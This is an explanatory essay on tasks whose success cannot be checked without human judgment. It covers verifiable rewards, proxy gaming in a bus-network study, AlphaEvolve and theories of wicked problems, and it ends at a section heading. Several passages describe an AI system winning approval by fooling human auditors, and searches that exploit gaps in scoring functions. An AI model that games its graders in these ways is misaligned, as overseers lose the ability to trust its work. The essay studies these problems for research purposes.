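# Tasks whose success criteria cannot be stated without human judgment

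## What it means for a task to need a human judge

A machine can check some kinds of work. A program can confirm that a list is in order, and a proof checker can confirm that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it. Other work seems to need a person to judge whether the advice helped, whether the explanation was clear or whether the safety margin is wide enough. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because developers train systems by scoring their output. People can score far fewer explanations than a computer can score proofs, and a system trained on people's approval may learn to win it by means other than good work.

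### A transit network that looks good

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Engineers have built an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities across most kinds of intellectual work, and want it to design a new city's mass transit system. They first test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, using data from a made-up city and then from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The engineers then have to decide whether to build one.

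Kumar and Garrabrant answer that this depends on whether the system contains a *human model*, their term for a learned model of what people value, approve of or do. For example, a human model might predict whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. A system with such a model can reach an approved design by using information about transit or about the people who approve. The engineers cannot tell which happened by auditing the design, because their audit is itself an act of human approval. Among the possible designs that look good, more will really be good if the system uses information about transit than if it uses information about what looks good to people. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers, whose marks become a weaker sign of knowing the subject as they rise. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem completely,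 since engineers who keep rejecting odd designs and debugging the system will also drift towards designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker, because it acts only occasionally and from outside the system.

Kumar and Garrabrant therefore ask for more research on systems that do useful work without modelling people. Such research faces what they call the specification problem: "how to correctly specify desired (and only desired) behaviour in complex domains". A system that models people can learn what "a good network" means from what people say and do. For a system that does not, someone has to restate the useful task as an exact task that makes no reference to human wishes. Kumar and Garrabrant have no method for this. They concede that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about, and that the transit task is hard to restate this way because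 the network is for people to use. If most useful tasks can be restated this way, the kind of system they consider easier to audit is also worth having. If few can, anyone who wants useful AI will have to rely on human models or human graders.

### Scores, proxies and a real bus network

A much smaller version of the transit designer exists. Holliday (2025), in *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design*, a doctoral thesis at McGill University, laid out bus routes for Laval, a city next to Montreal. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score higher. Holliday's program builds a network piece by piece, gets nothing along the way, and at the end receives the negative of this cost:

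C = α·w_p·C_p + (1 − α)·w_o·C_o + β·C_c

Here C_p is the average passenger's trip time, with five minutes added for every transfer. C_o is the total driving time of all the routes, which stands in for the operator's expense. C_c penalises broken constraints, such as when no chain of buses connects two places people travel between. The constants w_p and w_o bring the first two terms to a similar scale, and β sets the size of the penalty. The planner chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much passengers' time counts relative to the operator's expense.

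Researchers on language models call a score a verifiable reward when no person takes part in computing it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training such models, calls the reward verifiable "because a program decides it". In mathematics the program compares an answer with the known result, and in coding it runs tests. Where no such program exists, developers commonly ask people to compare outputs and then train the model on a score learned from the comparisons. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the two methods as complements and considers human feedback still necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses expert writing as its example of work without a programmatic check. Even where a check exists, it may be able to show only that an output is wrong, because passing it means only that none of the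 faults it tests for turned up. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from this asymmetry.

Holliday combined the trained program with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters networks and keeps the better ones, and used simulation to compare the resulting networks with Laval's existing one.

| Network | Average trip time (minutes) | Total route time (minutes) |
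|---|---|---|
| Existing network | 124.6 | 23,954 |
| α = 0 (only operator's expense counts) | 113.4 | 18,171 |
| α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 19,978 |
| α = 1 (only passengers' time counts) | 60.4 | 42,600 |

These scores are good, but when Holliday looked at the map of one network for α = 0, he found twelve two-stop routes, all along the same short stretch of street. Most of the other networks for that setting had a similar cluster. The network met every constraint, including his requirement of exactly 43 routes. The search had apparently connected the city with fewer, and the best-scoring way to reach 43 was to make the remaining routes as short as the rules allowed.

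Holliday's cost is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which here is a good bus network. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop reflecting what people want once someone optimises it. A low total driving time may be a fair sign of thrift in a network that human planners drew, but in a network found by searching for low driving time, it can also mean that the twelve routes are useless.

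### What counts as a judgment-dependent task

A criterion is the rule or test that determines whether an output succeeds. A task is *judgment-dependent* if no one can state, without relying on a person's verdict, what would make an output good. Such a task can still have a clear criterion. For example, a city could hold a referendum to apply the criterion "A good network is one that most residents approve of", but the task would still be judgment-dependent because the criterion relies on the residents' verdicts.

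Many tasks are hard to check but do not depend on human judgment. To learn whether a new bus network shortens real journeys in Laval, the city would have to run the buses for months and collect records. It would know in advance what to look for in those records, so the obstacle is time and money.

Disagreement among experts is also a poor guide to whether a task needs a human judge. Two planners may disagree sharply about whether ridership will rise, but passenger counts will settle the question. Conversely, a room of planners may agree within seconds that a map is confusing, even though none of them can say what rule it breaks.

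It is harder to distinguish tasks that need a human judge from tasks whose criterion exists but has not been written down. The twelve routes are an example of the second kind. Nobody had told the program that a route must add something to the network, and a person who sees the map notices the fault. But a rule for this is not hard to write (say, that removing the route must make some trip longer). Once the rule is added, a program can apply it, and no person needs to check for that fault again.

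A task with an unwritten criterion looks the same from outside as a task with none, because in both cases people say they know a good result when they see it. Writing a criterion down shows that it was there all along if people's verdicts then add nothing to it. Failing to write one down is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the next attempt may succeed. Much of the argument over what machines can learn without human graders is, in effect, a disagreement about whether future attempts will succeed.

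### Verdicts that report and verdicts that make it so

When a radiologist reads a scan and says that the patient has a tumour, the verdict is evidence of a fact that does not depend on what the radiologist thinks, and a biopsy can overturn the verdict. No comparable test can check an audience's response to a comedian's joke. Levinson (1998) argues in *Humour* that something is funny if it pleases appropriate people through their grasping it, with the sort of pleasure that tends towards laughter. If that is right, the audience's response is part of what makes the joke good.

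The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the "Euthyphro Contrast", after the dialogue in which Plato has Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others, and disagree about which fact explains the other. The general form, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, is

x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under certain conditions.

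The formula "a thing has a property if and only if careful observers in suitable conditions judge that it does" can be true of both shapes and colours. Such observers judge a surface square because it is square, whereas on Wright's account their judgments in normal conditions determine which things are red. The conditions must be specified in substantive terms. If they amount to "whatever it takes to get the answer right", the formula is true even of circles, as Antti Kauppinen points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, and it no longer distinguishes colours from shapes.

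For machines the contrast has a practical consequence. Where a verdict is evidence, a better instrument can retire the judge: a program that trains on biopsy results might come to read scans better than any radiologist. Where the verdict is part of the goodness, a program can predict it, perhaps cheaply and very well, but when the prediction and a suitable audience disagree, it is the prediction that is wrong. To do without audiences, one would need a stated condition sufficient for people to find a thing funny. Philosophers of humour do not have one. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy it goes by the name of the field's "Holy Grail". (A single listener can of course be wrong about a joke, by being tired or missing the pun, which is why Levinson needs the word "appropriate". Deciding who is appropriate may take judgment as well.)

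A cricket umpire's decision is harder to classify. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* describes a ball that strikes the batsman's leg and then carries to the wicketkeeper, who catches it before it touches the ground. The umpire is unsure only whether the ball brushed the bat first. If it did, the batsman is out caught, and if it didn't, he is out "leg before wicket", a rule that applies when the leg stops a ball that would have hit the wicket. Because the umpire isn't certain which rule applies, he cannot give the batsman out under either, even though one of them must apply.

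Whether the ball touched the bat is a question of fact, like whether the tumour is there, and a good enough camera could settle it. The umpire has the authority to decide how play goes on, but his ruling can still be mistaken because its correctness depends on what happened. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, he granted that judges have some discretion but denied that it turns the law into that game. He did think that judges make new law where the existing rules run out, so even a task full of rules may have cases where the verdict creates the answer. Having authority is also separate from helping to make something good. An audience in a comedy club has no authority over anyone, but its laughter helps to make the joke funny.

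### Where judgment enters a transit design

Human judgment can enter a task such as transit design at four stages: choosing the goal, writing the criterion, grading each output, and accepting the result for use. Asking whether the task as a whole needs a human judge is too coarse because it doesn't separate these stages.

The first thing a person may have to judge is the task's goal. Jarrett Walker, a consultant who redesigns bus networks, has spent much of his career on this problem. In *Basics*, a post on his blog Human Transit, he imagines a town with 18 buses. If all of them run on the busiest streets, waits are short and ridership is high, but some neighbourhoods have no service. If they are spread over every street, everyone lives near a stop, but waits are long and few people ride. Both networks cost the same. Walker writes that there is "no technical answer" to how the buses should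 be divided between ridership and coverage. Reno, Nevada, chose 80 percent for ridership and 20 percent for coverage, according to Streetsblog USA's *Jarrett Walker Empty Buses Serve a Purpose* (2013), and Walker makes a point of never recommending a number. In Houston, as Walker and Yuen recount, elected leaders shifted the balance away from coverage knowing that people in some areas would lose their buses and be angry.

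When Holliday wrote the criterion, he fixed the number of routes and the five-minute penalty, a common figure in research on such networks. The planner's α is also set at this stage. Holliday made a less visible choice when he prepared the data. His survey of travel in Laval included trips between places that the existing buses do not connect, and he set the demand for those trips to zero to keep the comparison with the existing network fair. That is reasonable for a comparison, but it meant that no network could score better by connecting those places, so he had already answered part of Walker's question about coverage.

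Holliday's program needed nobody at the grading stage, because people had already applied their judgment to the formula and the data. The engineers in Kumar and Garrabrant's story have no formula, so they look at each sandbox design and say whether it seems good. A system with a model of what they approve of could mislead them at this step.

Even when a result scores well, someone still has to decide whether to accept it. At α = 0.5, Holliday's networks beat the existing one on both trip time and route time. But they send an average of about one route to the Cartier terminal, which has a metro station, while the existing network sends 38. Holliday infers from the existing map that Laval's planners clearly care about the metro link to Montreal. That priority may waste buses, or it may serve a purpose that average trip time captures badly. Someone at the transit agency has to decide before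 the new routes can run, though the decision won't make the network a good one.

People hold roughly three views on how much of this judgment machines could take over. One is that engineers can build an automatic check for most useful work with enough effort. Another is that some problems, which researchers call ill-structured or wicked, have no criterion for success until people judge. The third is that people must stay involved, but their judgment can be confined to a small part of the work. This last view bears on a 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

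## The view that most useful work can be given an automatic check

Optimists about automatic checking claim that people can build tests for far more work than sceptics expect, even if there is no test yet for something like good advice. They also claim that a machine trained on enough of these tests will improve at work that nobody has built a test for.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei begins *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* by observing that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking can also be harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy.

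Verifier's law holds that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how verifiable the task is. Wei counts a task as verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
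- Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions by how good they are, where a cruder one would only pass or fail them.

He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

Wei treats verifiability as something that preparation can improve. Marking a competition maths problem is tedious without an answer key and trivial with one. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but someone with a good set of test cases can check any number of programs in moments. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but the checker will still need to look up obscure players. If a sceptic points to an uncheckable task, the optimist can therefore reply that nobody has done the preparation yet. A rule against the useless routes in Holliday's bus networks would be preparation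 of this kind.

### One training step

Suppose a model receives a competition problem and writes eight attempts at a solution. A program compares the final answer of each attempt with the key and gives it 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two attempts are right. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then turns each score r into an advantage A by comparing it with the other scores for the same problem:

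A = (r − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct attempts slightly more probable and the wrong ones slightly less. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and that problem contributes nothing to training.

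When a program marks a model's attempts, nobody judges which line of reasoning was good. Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if a person has to mark each attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as a company can pay people to mark. If a program does the marking, the main limit is computing power.

### AlphaEvolve

A check can also drive a search that leaves the language model unchanged. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system of this sort at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and a function that scores any version of it. To look for the largest graph with some property, for example, the function runs the program to get a graph, confirms that the property holds and returns the graph's size. The system then repeats a loop:

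1. It draws a program from a database of earlier ones, with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores, and a language model proposes edits.
3. It applies the edits, runs the scoring function on the new program and stores the result in the database.

The system uses high-scoring programs to produce new ones in later rounds. One search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Novikov and colleagues also tested the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent.

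The range of problems the system can handle is more impressive than any one of these results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems. They concede that experts using older methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but preparing a problem usually took them a few hours at most, which fits the optimistic view that checks are easy to build.

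### Rewards from the world

Many useful tasks have neither an answer key nor a short scoring function. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems can learn such tasks from *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the consequences of an action. They prefer these to an expert's advance judgment, such as a rating of a cake recipe that no one has baked, because a system that learns from such ratings cannot discover methods that the expert undervalues. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. The user would state a goal in ordinary words, and the system would learn which signals measure progress toward it, using the user's feedback to correct its choice.

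This improves on prejudgment and extends automatic scoring to work that no answer key covers, but it does not always remove the human judge. Silver and Sutton count a diner's report that the cake was tasty as a grounded reward, and that report is a person's judgment, made after eating the cake. Heart rate can be measured without a person's judgment, but it is a proxy for fitness, and someone has to notice if the system improves heart rate without improving fitness.

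### What systems have reached on checkable tasks

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

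Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar climb on a task with a fixed measure of success. The company, which develops the Claude models, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Anthropic warns that the size of the multiple depends on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison between models matters more than the number.)

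Developers publish too little about their training to show how much of either rise came from verifiable rewards. Still, both rises are what verifier's law predicts for tasks like these.

### How accurate a check has to be

The low-noise requirement may be less strict than it sounds. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions. Other language models graded each answer against a prepared list of items. Three expensive models then scored the results and served as the reference for measuring each training grader's accuracy.

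Training with a more accurate grader did not always produce a better model. On the medical questions, one model reached 0.46 after training with the grader Grok 4.20 but only 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss agreed with the reference models more often. With Gemma 4 26B, a far cheaper grader than Grok, it reached 0.45. Using Gemma throughout would have cost about 99 percent less than using the expensive graders, and models trained with it scored on average within 0.01 of those trained with the best grader tried. However, training with the weakest grader left the smallest model scoring well below where it had started.

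Training may tolerate these grading errors partly because of how it calculates advantages. If a grader marks all eight attempts down by the same amount, every advantage stays the same, so training with a harsh grader can work as well as training with a fair one. A grader that prefers confident answers to correct ones does change the advantages, because its error raises some attempts above others. Plesner and colleagues would have struggled to detect that kind of error if the expensive models shared it, since their only check against people was a review by two experts of 50 reference gradings, which found no mistakes. The study gives good evidence that training still works when the grader disagrees with a better grader, but it leaves open whether training works when the grader is wrong about what a good answer is.

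### Who agrees, and who wrote the key

Verifier's law describes what follows once a task has the five properties, but it gives no reason to think that most useful tasks have them or could acquire them. Wei lists as a requirement that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. The optimist and the sceptic dispute whether people do agree, or would if someone did the preparation. Wei claims less than others might infer from his law. He expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on verifiable tasks than on others.

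His main evidence is that most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he remarks that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers picked these tasks because they could check them, so AI's success on them is weak evidence of how common such tasks are in ordinary work. Another of his examples counts against the optimistic view. He says that writing the code behind Instagram takes a team years, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site works. That check relies on human judgment, and the layperson is not a very good judge, since she can see that her photos load but not whether strangers can read her messages.

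Answer keys are human work too, even in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Anthropic notes that benchmarks often saturate below 100 percent because some questions are ambiguous and others are impossible to solve. These errors are evidence that automatic checks require expert labour, which someone who thinks most useful work can be checked automatically can accept. A proof can still show that an answer in a mathematics key is wrong, whatever its author thinks. A key for good advice is a harder case, because someone who doubted an entry could get a second opinion but not a proof.

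AlphaEvolve's users run into the same division of labour. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited gaps in the scoring function. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the check samples it only at certain points, the search may find one that dips below zero in between. They also found that the system did much better when an expert on the problem used it. For one construction, telling it that a better size was possible led it to results it had missed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how mathematicians use the system, compares this process to ordinary science, where many details of an experiment emerge only once it is under way. In all these cases, people use judgment to write the criterion. That work can be completed, because the mathematicians knew what "positive" meant before the search exploited the gap.

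Several groups have tried to extend the method to work without such definitions. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) recasts open-ended tasks as multiple-choice questions, so that a model's answer can be right or wrong. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains creative writing with a language-model grader that compares pieces in pairs, using principles of good writing, and reports that training is stable. Both methods automate scoring, but neither shows that the criterion is independent of human judgment, because something still has to determine which option is right or which story is better, and readers are the only authority on stories. Toner gives a clearer example, a poem that must meet stated constraints. A program can easily check the constraints, but a dreadful poem can satisfy them all.

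### Whether skill at checkable tasks spreads

Optimists can reply that tasks without an automatic check don't need one if enough skill carries over from tasks that have one. For example, a model that learns from mathematics to notice its mistakes, go back and break a problem into parts may use those habits when it gives advice.

The boldest evidence comes from Anthropic, which says that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including those that "feel 'squishier'", such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. On its most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. The claim also covers only capabilities that Anthropic can measure, so a skill that resists measurement cannot show up as an exception.

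In a further test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Claude was again the judge, this time knowing how the session ended. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time, so the judge was not simply favouring machines. The improvement is therefore believable, but it doesn't show that skills transferred from checked tasks, because Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of those tasks from the effects of people's preferences and everything else in the models' training.

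Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, did separate them, on a much smaller scale. They trained copies of a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes) by the same method on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. Some copies earned points for matching an answer key, and others earned them from a *reward model*, a program trained on people's comparisons of replies. The last two columns below show how often, in percent, a language-model judge preferred the copy's replies to a fixed rival's.

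| Training | Maths test (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths problems, answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, answer key | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training only on checked mathematics did improve chat performance, producing 45 percent of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval and 71 percent on Arena-Hard. Some of this improvement may be shallow, since the starting model had little practice in answering users and any training that taught it to reply in an orderly way would help. More checked data did not obviously close the gap with chat training. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on mathematics.

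Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger. The copy trained on chat had no answer key in its training, yet it almost matched the mathematics copy on MATH500 and fell behind mainly on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness from the comparisons it was trained on. If so, training on human judgments improved these models' mathematics more than training on mathematics improved their conversation. However, the models were small and answered single questions without extended reasoning. The judges of conversation were also language models, and may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second judge, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for chat training. Chat training still scored higher, but the size of the gap depends on the judge.

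Toner herself guesses that developers will find automatic checks for only a small share of what people want from AI, but that the resulting skill will spread far enough for small, hand-picked sets of examples to teach the rest. On this view, checked training should make it easier for a model to learn from people afterwards. In one relevant result from Yin and colleagues, a copy that trained on mathematics and then on the 5,000 chat prompts scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval, below the 61.2 of the copy that trained on chat alone. The two scored about the same on Arena-Hard. The first copy ended up better at mathematics, but its checked training gave it no visible head start in conversation.

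### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would use copies of one model at several sizes. Some would get increasing amounts of training on checkable tasks only, while others would learn from people's judgments of the kind of work in question, such as advice or explanation. The researchers would fix the test tasks in advance so that nobody could later drop tasks on which the models failed to improve. People who need the advice, rather than a language model, would judge the results without knowing which copy wrote them.

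In the small study, training on automatically checked tasks alone produced 45 percent of the improvement on AlpacaEval that came from training on human verdicts. If that share climbs towards 100 percent as models and training grow, developers can leave most useful work without a check and still get it done well. If it levels off, they will need human verdicts for the remainder. They could estimate how many by training more copies on checked tasks first, then counting the human verdicts each needs to catch up with a copy trained only on human verdicts.

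## The view that some problems have no criterion until people judge

Since the 1960s, some researchers in psychology, design and city planning have argued that certain problems have no criterion for success that could be written down in advance. They say people work out what a good solution is while looking for one, or when they see the result. Optimists who say that nobody has written the check yet assume that such a criterion already exists.

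### A fugue with one requirement

In 1961 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky called a problem well-defined if "we are given some systematic way to decide when a proposed solution is acceptable". *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains* (Aleven, Ashley and colleagues) traces the idea to John McCarthy, another founder of the field. Minsky did not describe the problems outside his definition. The psychologist Walter Reitman tried to describe them after studying someone working on one. *On fugues and functionalism* (Bell, 2020) reconstructs his work.

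Around 1960 Reitman and the pianist Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud at the piano as he wrote a fugue, a piece in which a melody overlaps with imitations of itself. At the outset, almost the only requirement was, in Reitman's words, "that the end product be a fugue". Reitman called this an open constraint, meaning an incompletely specified one.

The other constraints arose as the composer worked. Early on, he tried a counter-melody, a second line to go with the theme, and dropped it at once because it was "repetitive of the theme itself", an objection he could only have had after choosing a theme. Reitman called this "constraint proliferation". The composer also kept wanting to write "pianistically", in a way that suits the piano, a constraint the task did not mention.

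Reitman had hoped to model the composer with the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. That program cannot start without a description of the solution or a test for it. Reitman found that he could not fit important parts of the composer's behaviour into it, so he designed Argus, a program that could work on problems out of order and let new ideas interrupt it. Argus did not write fugues, and Reitman thought a program that could write them was still years away.

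The fugue is weaker evidence for a missing criterion than it seems. Teachers of counterpoint have taught composers for centuries that a counter-melody should have its own identity. The composer presumably knew this before he started, and Sánchez could have written it down in advance. It is much less clear that anyone could have specified how much repetition would be too much for a theme that did not exist yet.

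### Simon's architect

Simon took up Reitman's question himself. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists six conditions that people have proposed for calling a problem well structured:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider in between.
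3. It can represent the moves between these states, including moves it considers that turn out to be illegal.
4. It can represent any knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Designing a house meets almost none of these conditions. The architect begins with no definite test for a good design. No list of possible materials could be complete (Simon's own includes ice and camel hides). Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, and Simon doubts that Wright intended this.

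Simon nevertheless thinks the architect's method is quite ordinary. The client supplies a family size and a budget, and the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. The architect then thinks of other things to settle, such as the lot, the style and the type of frame. When he gets to the heating, he remembers or looks up that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit, that winter nights fall to −5 and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. For the time being, he has a well-structured problem. Simon therefore calls the task well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large".

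Simon says a machine could work the same way by alternating between a problem solver and a large memory, which would supply new requirements and options whenever something in the design called them up. He concludes that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that AI needs no fundamentally new methods to handle the ill-structured ones. He says it is not much of an exaggeration that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that people have formalised for a solver.

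His evidence for the vague boundary is that theorem proving and chess, the usual examples of well-structured problems, also fail some of the conditions. Someone proving a theorem may need an idea from outside the formal system. A chess player cannot calculate the best move, so she relies on a rough measure of how good a position is and revises her plans as her opponent replies.

But both examples have a definite criterion for success, which the house lacks. A proof checker can still confirm the proof, and both players can recognise checkmate. Chess was difficult because it required so much calculation, and computers now play better than any person under the same definition of winning. *Concepts, structures, and goals*, a later attempt to define such problems, distinguishes possibilities that Simon treats as one. A problem's concepts, relations or criteria may be unspecified, open-textured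 (without a sharp boundary, like "too repetitive") or intractable. Simon shows that intractability comes in degrees, but a larger memory will supply a missing criterion only if it already contains that criterion.

Handbooks give the heating requirement for a house and hundreds of others, but they are less help when requirements conflict. Simon's other example, the design of a battleship, shows this. He quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's account of how the British Admiralty designed one. Separate departments dealt with the guns, engines, torpedoes and so on, and Simon is struck by how well structured each department's part was. But their requirements conflicted, so about fourteen departments took part in a final settlement, using round-table conferences to look for "the compromises which will least impair the value of the ship", and a board had to approve the result. None of the departments' own tests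 measured the value of the ship. Simon describes the settlement as a search for modifications, or a decision to sacrifice some criteria for others, but he doesn't say what would make one sacrifice better than another.

### Wicked problems

Also in 1973, Rittel and Webber, professors of design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that the real difficulty lies in this last kind of decision. They asked why the American public had turned against its planners, highway engineers and educators after these professions had paved the streets and piped clean water into nearly every building. Their answer was that people had broadly agreed about what was wrong in those cases, and that the remaining problems were of another kind. They call a problem "tame" if it is like solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. They call planning problems "wicked",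 meaning tricky or malignant rather than morally evil.

They give wicked problems ten properties, and five of these bear on whether there is a criterion.

A wicked problem has *no definitive formulation*, because what a planner needs to know about it depends on which solutions she has in mind. The problem of poverty includes the schools if people are poor because they lack skills, and the clinics if they are poor because they are ill. Rittel and Webber apply the same point to optimisation. A computer can search for the best score once a planner has a measure of performance, such as Holliday's cost for bus networks, but constructing the measure was "the wicked part of the problem".

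Such problems also have *no stopping rule*. A planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, and could always have done better. But the lack of a stopping rule doesn't show that a criterion is missing. AlphaEvolve's search for ever larger graphs has an exact score, but there may be no way to tell when it has reached the maximum.

Solutions to planning problems are good or bad, not true or false. Any qualified person can check the solution to an equation, but many parties are equally entitled to judge a plan, and they judge it by their own interests and values. None has the power to set a rule for the others.

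There is *no immediate and no ultimate test* of a plan, because its consequences spread for years and later harms may outweigh early gains. Part of the difficulty is waiting for evidence, but people can also disagree about what the evidence would have to show. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that hires more police to reduce street crime. Arrests go up, and so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. A supporter can say that crime would have risen faster without the extra officers. A comparison with similar cities might test that factual claim, though Rittel and Webber would doubt that any two cities are similar enough. She can also point to the arrests, but a comparison cannot show whether arrests were what the city wanted.

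Finally, the planner has *no right to be wrong*. People who live beside a bad motorway blame its planner, whereas scientists don't blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails. This property is about responsibility, and it can hold even when success is easy to check. A bridge engineer has no right to be wrong either, though everyone can see whether the bridge is standing. For a machine, the property mainly limits how it can be trained, since a method that needs eight attempts at every problem cannot be used on real cities.

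The other five properties make wicked problems hard to search and learn from. No one can list the possible solutions or the permitted moves. Each problem is essentially unique, and each attempt has effects that nobody can undo. Every problem is a symptom of another one, and the explanation that people choose for it determines the remedy.

### The argument, premise by premise

Rittel and Webber do not set their reasoning out in steps, but the part that concerns criteria comes to this:

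1. A problem is a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, so anyone who states a problem has already taken a stand on values.
2. The people affected hold different values, and there is no accepted theory for ranking them.
3. Therefore no test fixed beforehand can settle whether a solution succeeded.

The first premise is also true of tame problems. A cholera epidemic is a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, but almost everyone agrees that it should end. Stating a problem may always involve values, but this causes trouble only where people's values differ.

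So the argument depends on the second premise. To support it, Rittel and Webber point out that social science has never found a social-welfare function, a formula that would combine everyone's interests into a single measure of what is best for society. They add that Americans used to agree almost universally that full employment and high production benefited everyone, but that this agreement was breaking down as people began to worry about pollution. The example supports the premise, but it also shows that people can agree on a large question of policy for a while, and presumably such agreement can form as well as dissolve. The second premise is therefore true of particular problems at particular times.

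The conclusion then follows only if "settle" means settling the matter for everyone. A city could decide in advance that a new motorway succeeds if it shortens the average commute by ten minutes, and officials could apply this test and get an answer. But people who lost their homes to the motorway would not accept that passing the test made it a good one, and the test could not show them that they were mistaken. Some philosophers would say that one side may still be right, but that does not help a planner who cannot demonstrate it. Rittel and Webber establish that a test cannot settle the matter for people who reject the values behind it, which is an important result but a weaker one than the claim that no criterion exists.

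### Wickedness by degrees

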